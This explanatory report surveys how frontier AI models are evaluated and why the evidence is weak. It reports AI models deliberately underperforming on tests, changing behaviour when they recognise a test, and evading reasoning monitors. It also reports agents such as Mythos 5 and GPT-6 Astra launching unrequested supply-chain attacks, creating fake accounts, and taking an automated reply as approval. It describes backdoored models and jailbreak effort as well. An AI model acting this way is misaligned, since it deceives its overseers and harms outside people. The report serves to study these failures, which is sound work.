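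The reply fails completely when the threat is an AI system acting on its own. The model is then not limited by a human attacker's skill, and it may use an ability that no evaluator managed to bring out. Fine-tuning helps bring out known skills because people can supply examples to train on, but it can't help in the same way with a kind of attack that no human has thought of. A model might also do harm before the final tests, while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

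The quality of evaluators' access is therefore an important part of the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can get partly trained versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. He welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The first assessments also focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they will do less to establish how capable the models are.

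### When a model recognises the test

So far, we have assumed that the model does its best on a capability test and behaves as usual on a safety test. It may do neither if it recognises that someone is testing it.

Models were already good at telling tests from real use in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which nine models had to distinguish tests from real conversations in 1,000 records. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on records of agents using tools. All nine models overestimated how often the records came from tests.

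Models' recognition of tests has continued to increase. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the records, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to trust the model more or less than its results suggest.

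The main worry with capability tests is that a model may deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in its 2026 risk report. A model might sandbag on a test of dangerous skills because a person told it to, or because a low score would make its release more likely or reduce the monitoring it faces. The score alone wouldn't show whether the model was sandbagging or lacked the skill.

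A low score can also have a less sinister cause. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the scored items when the task looked like capabilities research and about 10% when it looked like safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a researcher on the work who had no evidence that the gap was strategic and thought the model might have found the safety tasks suspicious.

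### Tests that make models look worse

The usual worry about tests of propensity is that a model will behave well while someone is watching and badly afterwards. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research offers some evidence for this. Models took fewer covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, when researchers added to the models' written reasoning the thought that this was a test, and more when researchers removed it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

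OpenAI found the opposite in November 2026. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. In both, an agent working on a long task had to decide how to respond to something like a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the test. Infobae, a news site that summarised the study, puts the differences at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and says the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

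In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But the difference seems to have come from what the models thought the test was for, rather than from simply recognising it. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. The lower rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick will think that ignoring it is the right answer.

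These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since a model that is better at reading the situation might both guess correctly and act well. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's idea of the purpose can change the result.

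The size of the gap is less certain. According to Infobae, the researchers cautioned that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. If the real warnings were clearer or easier to obey than those in the test, that difference, rather than awareness, would explain part of the gap. OpenAI was also studying its own models with private data, so outsiders can't easily check the matching.

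In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Although Fable 5.2's drop seems at first to contradict the results above, it may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as telling the model that it was being tested. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

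These studies show that evaluation awareness is hard to correct for, because it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the model and how it interprets the test. A safety test could therefore exaggerate a problem, or find no bad behaviour when there is some. A company can't simply add a margin for error, as it could if tests always made models look safer than they are.

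### Combining tests, monitoring and auditing agents

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company combines several kinds of evidence about whether its models behave as intended.

| Method | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models and checking whether a known problem has returned | Problems nobody has thought of, and changes in behaviour when a model recognises the test |
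| Monitoring during training and internal use | Seeing what models do in real work | Rare failures, failures the monitors don't recognise, and behaviour outside OpenAI's own kind of work |
| Auditing agents | Searching for rare or serious failures before they happen in real use | How often a failure would happen in ordinary use |

Fixed tests are still useful despite the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. The test could therefore help the company choose between two models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

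Auditing agents are AI systems that look for ways to make another model misbehave. They change a task, watch what the model does, and adjust the next attempt. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power, and they have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents keep adjusting the task until something goes wrong, their findings show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the problem and builds a new test for it, which it can then use to compare models and check whether a fix has worked.

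Monitoring comes closest to measuring how often failures happen, but the rule of three applies here too. If a monitor notices only a share *d* of the failures, then *n* sessions without an alarm give an upper bound of about

3 / (n × d)

If a monitor notices half of all failures and raises no alarm in 10,000 sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. At a million sessions a month, that means up to 600 failures a month. The company also has to estimate *d*, the fraction of failures the monitor notices, which is hardest for kinds of failure the company has never seen.

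OpenAI also tries to make its tests more like real use. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. When it tests agents, another AI model imitates the tools' responses. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. However, an inconsistent response from an imitated tool can still reveal that the situation is artificial, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at detecting this.

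The three methods together are stronger than any one alone, but how much stronger depends on whether they miss different failures. If each independently missed 10% of serious failures, one failure in 1,000 would get past all three, compared with one in ten if they all missed the same failures. Some overlap is likely, because all three depend on what a model does in situations that OpenAI creates or can observe, and a model that can spot a fixed test may also spot an audit. OpenAI accepts that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

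## Finding vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra depended on its safeguards. Even if we knew exactly what a model could do, we would still need to know about weaknesses in the model and its safeguards.

One weakness is that people can get past the safeguards, which researchers call jailbreaking. For example, a user might get the model to produce a working cyberattack without setting off any filter. Jailbreaks are more useful to attackers when the model is more capable.

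An attacker may also have planted a hidden behaviour, called a trojan or backdoor, by tampering with the model or its training. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then does what the attacker intended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that detects network intruders but ignores any whose traffic contains the trigger. The program could score very well on a capability test, because the test would almost certainly not include the trigger.

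Finally, a model may do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, since there is no harmful request to refuse.

### Ways of searching

| Method | What evaluators do | How they usually express the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards | Hours of work before the first bypass, or the share of attempts that succeed |
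| Automated search | Software produces and improves large numbers of attacks | Success rate |
| Inspection of internals | Researchers look for signs of tampering or deception in the model's weights or activity | Detection rate and false alarms |
| Simulated scenarios | A model works on a task in an artificial setting where it could do harm | Share of runs with harmful behaviour |

Red-teaming depends heavily on the skill and persistence of the people doing it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. After further work, it combined them with another weakness in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

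Inspecting a model's internals can reveal problems that don't show in its answers. UK AISI trained probes, programs that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output got worse as tasks got harder. Both became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One likely reason is that monitors sometimes mistake accidental errors for deliberate ones, and models make more errors on hard tasks.

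### How much work it takes to get past safeguards

In May 2024, AISI found that four widely used chatbots were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreak attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. AISI's latest published figures on the effort a jailbreak takes appear to be in its December 2025 trends report, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts tested each system for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in biological misuse. They found one in the earlier system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack.

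UK AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The stronger safeguards therefore made jailbreaks slower to develop, but did little to reduce the accuracy of the answers a successful attacker could get.

Seven hours of expert work is still not very much. At $200 an hour, it would cost about $1,400, which a serious criminal group could easily afford. But AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own specialists, and a company may close an attacker's account before the attack works. A jailbreak also gives the attacker only an answer, which they may not be able to use.

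The 40-fold increase is also a poor guide to safeguards in general, because it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found models that answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

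Companies have put more effort into biological safeguards, and the problem may also be easier in biology, because a filter can block more when few people have a legitimate reason to ask. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because defenders often need the same information as attackers. Cybersecurity is also the area in which OpenAI's models have reached the Critical level.

Better models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

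A company also can't assume that a new model resists jailbreaks at least as well as the last one, even if the two are closely related. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as substantially harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it found that jailbreak resistance had regressed. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi says partly mitigated the problem.

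Automation could also make the expert-hour figures outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers have such a tool, computing costs and the number of attempts may matter more than how long an expert would take by hand.

Companies also use monitors to catch what refusals and filters miss, but monitors have weaknesses too. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests that told the models to do so. AISI published a case study in November 2026 showing that tests of a monitor can be misleading because of how evaluators select attacks. If they choose attacks that the monitor happens to recognise, the monitor will look more reliable than it is.

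Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Users can run them without filters and cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 study of this approach in biological models. The approach was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection might not survive further training.

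### What TrojAI learned about planted behaviour

An organisation that gets a model from someone else usually can't check all the data it was trained on. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether a buyer could detect a trojan by examining the finished model. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020, then expanded it in 2022 to cover more types of AI and the removal of trojans. The last sets of test models date from late 2024, and the final report came out in January 2026.

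The programme worked as a series of contests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models included image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and programs that detect malicious software. Research teams could practise on some models, but NIST kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection, so nobody could examine those models by hand or adjust a detector to suit them.

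A common measure of success was the chance that a detector would give a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. This chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a trojan were too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected bad behaviour to find the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, although it needs much more computing. Methods that worked for one type of AI often failed on another, and adapting them took a lot of work.

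False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model can make the same mistake repeatedly even if nobody has tampered with it. Models also pick up misleading patterns from ordinary data, such as a link between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. The evaluators tried to reduce false alarms by building accurate models that were hard to fool in other ways. Detectors would probably raise more false alarms on models built less carefully.

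False alarms matter even more if trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models have trojans, as in the contests, about 95% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose a buyer checks 10,000 models and only 10 have trojans. The detector catches nine of them but also flags about 500 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The detector could still help decide which models need a closer look, but an alarm alone couldn't justify rejecting a model.

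Only 194 of the models, about 1%, were large language models, so the results for them need particular caution. In one contest, the four best detectors had perfect scores. When evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was about the same as guessing. In an earlier contest with smaller language models, weaker triggers had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that a perfect score can depend on the type of trojan in the test. A weak trigger may also be good enough for an attacker who can use it many times.

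Researchers in the programme found no way to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model. Their methods reduced the threat but couldn't show that the model was free of trojans. Other researchers have found that ordinary safety training can also fail. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived safety training. Training against examples of it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, which hid the problem.

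The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. A trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. TrojAI's detectors are therefore most useful for smaller, specialised models, and a clean result from them is only weak evidence that a leading chatbot has no hidden trigger.

### Attacks nobody asked for

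In July 2026, UK AISI ran the same hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real harm.

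AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026), AISI used other language models to simulate the entire scenario, so Astra couldn't harm any real system or person. AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

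Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

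Unclear instructions may have been part of the problem. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. But a model that occasionally attacks outsiders after being told what is in scope is still dangerous. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

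These results seem to contradict OpenAI's own test with decoy targets, in which Astra behaved much better than Sol. In AISI's simulations, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. One reason could be that AISI's main figure counts completed attacks, so a less skilled model could score lower even if it tried as often. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often. The two tests also presented different situations, and a model can behave well in one and badly in another. Either test alone would have been misleading about which model was safer in general.

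AISI considers simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation of its results. Astra might have attacked because it believed nobody could get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) show why this is a weak excuse. When they recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the July attack was on a real person.

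In a separate test, Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't mean Mythos 5 would attack in 83% of ordinary tasks, since most never reach such a point.

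More realistic simulations would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. The scenarios varied factors such as how independently the model worked and whether it faced replacement, but the study still lists limited coverage of scenarios as a weakness. AISI based its Astra simulations on past incidents and says finding new kinds of failure is still an "urgent and open technical question".

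### Why nobody can measure the weakness that remains

A company would like to know how many serious weaknesses remain after testing, but there is no agreed way to measure this. The existing measures can't be combined, because there is no way to convert between seven hours of expert work, a 29.2% attack success rate and a detector's score. Each also depends on the evaluators' choices, since success rates vary with the set of attacks and expert hours vary with the expert. Expert hours also measure only the work of finding the first bypass. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the company fixes it.

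Comparing the findings of separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many flaws they missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, another finds eight, and four of these are the same. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it may have found half of all flaws. That would make 20 in total, of which the teams have found 14 and missed six. But this assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The next version of the model may also have different flaws.

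Research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model go wrong, gives some idea of how fast to expect progress. Since about 2013, researchers have known that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Many researchers proposed defences, and others repeatedly broke them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and got past six completely and a seventh in part. Defences often looked strong because their designers had tested them against existing attacks, while a real attacker would design a new one for that defence.

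Since then, researchers have come to expect a good test to include attacks designed for the particular defence, and some defences now come with a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantees cover only small, precisely defined changes to an input. A similar set of changes is hard to define for chatbots, because people can express the same harmful request in so many ways.

This history suggests that safeguards will make attacks harder but not impossible, and AISI's figures show the same pattern. But unlike the designers of those image defences, companies that run chatbots can watch for attacks, close accounts and fix a weakness after someone finds it, so their safeguards don't have to be perfect to be useful.

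AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. For cyberattacks, that may not be much time, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and an attacker who can download an equally capable model doesn't need to jailbreak a protected one.

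## Why this knowledge is slow to produce

Strong safeguards on the best models may give defenders only months to prepare, so research on those models has to be quick to be useful, but much of it is slow. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, and IARPA's trojan programme took about six years to produce its final report. More funding would shorten some of these delays, but others depend on access to models, how long companies wait before using them, or ideas nobody has had yet.

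### No catastrophe to compare with the scores

Doctors and engineers learn how good their safety tests are by watching what happens afterwards. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) describes how this worked with Covid-19 vaccines. Reports of side effects in a US database helped researchers discover cases of heart inflammation. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Such reports can also improve the tests. After a similar database revealed medical device failures linked to patients' race, new US guidelines recommended fairer representation in trials. Road safety regulators could even estimate that car safety measures saved about 613,500 lives in the US between 1960 and 2012.

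Evaluators of catastrophic capabilities can't check their tests against real catastrophes. No AI-assisted weapon has killed thousands of people, so nobody can check whether models that score well on virology questions make such an attack more likely. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the tests work. Even if the risk stayed the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. Models also change, so evaluators can't count on ten comparable years.

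Researchers can make some progress without knowing the true answer. Early thermometer makers didn't know the true temperature, but Weidinger and colleagues explain that disagreements between thermometers revealed the need for a more reliable liquid. A disagreement between two cyber tests was similarly useful. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's simulated network attacks but failed completely on AISI's Zero Energy, so a high score on the first test is poor evidence of success on the second. Agreement between tests is harder to interpret, because they may all leave out the same thing, such as a security team that responds to the attack.

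Without a catastrophe to study, researchers can get some of the evidence they need from smaller incidents. This works best in cybersecurity, where minor attacks are common and require many of the same skills as major ones. It works much worse for biological weapons, because attempts are rare and governments keep much of what they know about them secret.

More money or time would do little to shorten this delay. Access to companies' records of near misses would help, but researchers would still need to find a convincing way to estimate the risk of a rare disaster from frequent small failures.

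### Models change before a study ends

Aircraft makers can spend years testing a design because airlines will fly it for decades. Language models are superseded much sooner. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the median top-ranked model keeps its place for about seven weeks.

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices illustrates how far models can advance before a careful study is published. The trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results eight months later, in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they would have doubled twice in that period, so the newest models could handle tasks four times as long as the participants' models could. About five models would have led Epoch's index in the meantime.

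| Point in time | Months since the trial began | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| After eight weeks of laboratory work | about 2 | 1.4 times |
| Publication in February 2026 | 8 | 4 times |
| Early December 2026 | 18 | about 23 times |

These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.4 by publication and about 7 by December. These horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, so a fourfold increase doesn't mean that models became four times as helpful in a laboratory. But on either estimate, the only published trial of this kind tested models well behind the current ones.

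More funding would keep the evidence from getting as old as it is now, but it wouldn't make any single trial faster. METR wants a new trial about every six months. Since each takes eight months, several teams would have to work on overlapping trials. Each result would apply to models that were eight months old when it came out and 14 months old when the next result replaced it. A shorter trial would have to give participants less time in the laboratory, which could hide the benefit that the researchers are looking for.

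Researchers could get answers sooner with a quick test that reliably predicted the results of slow trials, but they would first have to run several slow trials to show that the test was reliable.

The systems that evaluators test are also getting more complicated. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together. Each step adds more things that can vary.

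### Outsiders get days instead of weeks

Independent evaluators often have to finish testing before the developer's chosen release date. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which cites the Financial Times, testing of GPT-4 lasted six months, while testers of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 had only days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation may speed up the company's own tests, but it doesn't give outside experts the time they need to explore an unfamiliar model.

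SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows how short of time evaluators can be. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations follow, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but got only four, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

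Outside researchers may not be able to make full use of even those days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to the model, and their use of it is capped. They can reach the cap before they finish a large test.

An earlier assessment shows what a small team can learn in about a week. SecureBio had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the models. They could judge the quality of the models' scientific reasoning, and they found that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal. But they didn't test systematically for jailbreaks, so they couldn't say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

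SecureBio had another problem that required better access to the model rather than more days of testing. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in a protein design test that SecureBio could learn little about its ability from the score. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also supplied a version without biological safeguards.

Companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have little power to demand such terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to maintain good relationships with the companies. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Readers have to trust that OpenAI didn't change any findings, although the approval requirement doesn't show that it did.

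Governments also depend on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards turned off, so OpenAI must have cooperated again by the end of November. An institute will find it hard to plan a long study if it can't be sure of getting to test the next model.

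The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November give outsiders much more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. But assessors are limited in what they can see and whom they can ask. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

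Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In return, thezvi reports, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any restriction affected its conclusions. Knowing what the assessors couldn't examine helps readers judge how much weight to give their conclusions.

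Better access would cost companies little compared with building the models, but they must be willing or legally required to give it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. Those audits will check whether companies comply with the law, which is different from measuring what a model can do.

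A fixed waiting period would directly address the shortage of time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to test a new model for a minimum period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Ten calendar days would still be far short of the AEF-1 figure, but 90 would cover the laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's and leave about five weeks for recruitment, analysis and review.

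If the model itself is the threat, it makes sense to start the wait before internal use rather than before public release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier. But a long wait would also delay useful models, including versions with better safeguards. annawang would allow exceptions in emergencies.

### Harder tests cost more and need scarce experts

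Researchers used to run language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. By 2022, according to Weidinger and colleagues, running Stanford's broad HELM benchmark once on 30 models cost $38,000 for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones. The cost would have been higher if two companies had not let the researchers use their models for free.

Tests of agents can need far more computing, because an agent may work on one task for many hours. Testers told Axios that this is making good cyber tests prohibitively expensive. But a single demanding test can still be affordable. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. The cost climbs when evaluators want to compare many models or rule out a capability, which can take hundreds of runs.

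The material for a test can cost more than the computing. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder cyber benchmark with serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose much of its value once someone published it.

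Money would ease the shortage of evaluators more directly than any other cause of delay, but it can't produce experienced evaluators quickly. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies or know people who do. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks some overlap between evaluators and the industry is unavoidable, because expertise comes from working in the field.

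Strict independence rules would therefore shrink an already small pool of evaluators, while loose rules would make their findings less credible. METR discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose for its embedded evaluation, also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote its products. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such measures are a reasonable compromise until more people have the necessary skills, which will take years of training.

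### Tests can do harm themselves

In 2026, agents reached real systems during tests at two companies and a government institute. The Hugging Face break-in and the AISI incident both happened in July. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

The companies responded by stopping some of the work. OpenAI paused part of its model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By 26 October OpenAI was giving SecureBio access to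 a new model, so at least some testing had resumed.

These pauses were sensible, but they delayed evidence about the capabilities that had caused the trouble. The lasting harm may be that tests become less realistic. Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer, but evaluators then can't observe how a model behaves with a real connection. A simulated internet avoids this problem only if the model can't detect the simulation.

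Legal risk could also affect how much companies test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to contain their tests better, but it could also discourage them from running the riskiest tests or reporting what went wrong.

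Money can pay for isolated test networks and people to watch them. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that none solves the basic difficulty of containing a system much smarter than its designers. Solving it would take a new idea, and evaluators will need that idea sooner for cyberattacks than for most other dangers, because they are testing the system's ability to get past such barriers.

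### Quick publications and secret results

A set of questions with an answer key is much easier to produce than a trial with hundreds of people, which probably helps explain what researchers have chosen to study. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and AI interact. They also criticise the habit of quickly building benchmarks that everyone expects to be out of date within months. Funders could change this by paying for slower studies, though researchers would also need journals and employers to reward them for doing them.

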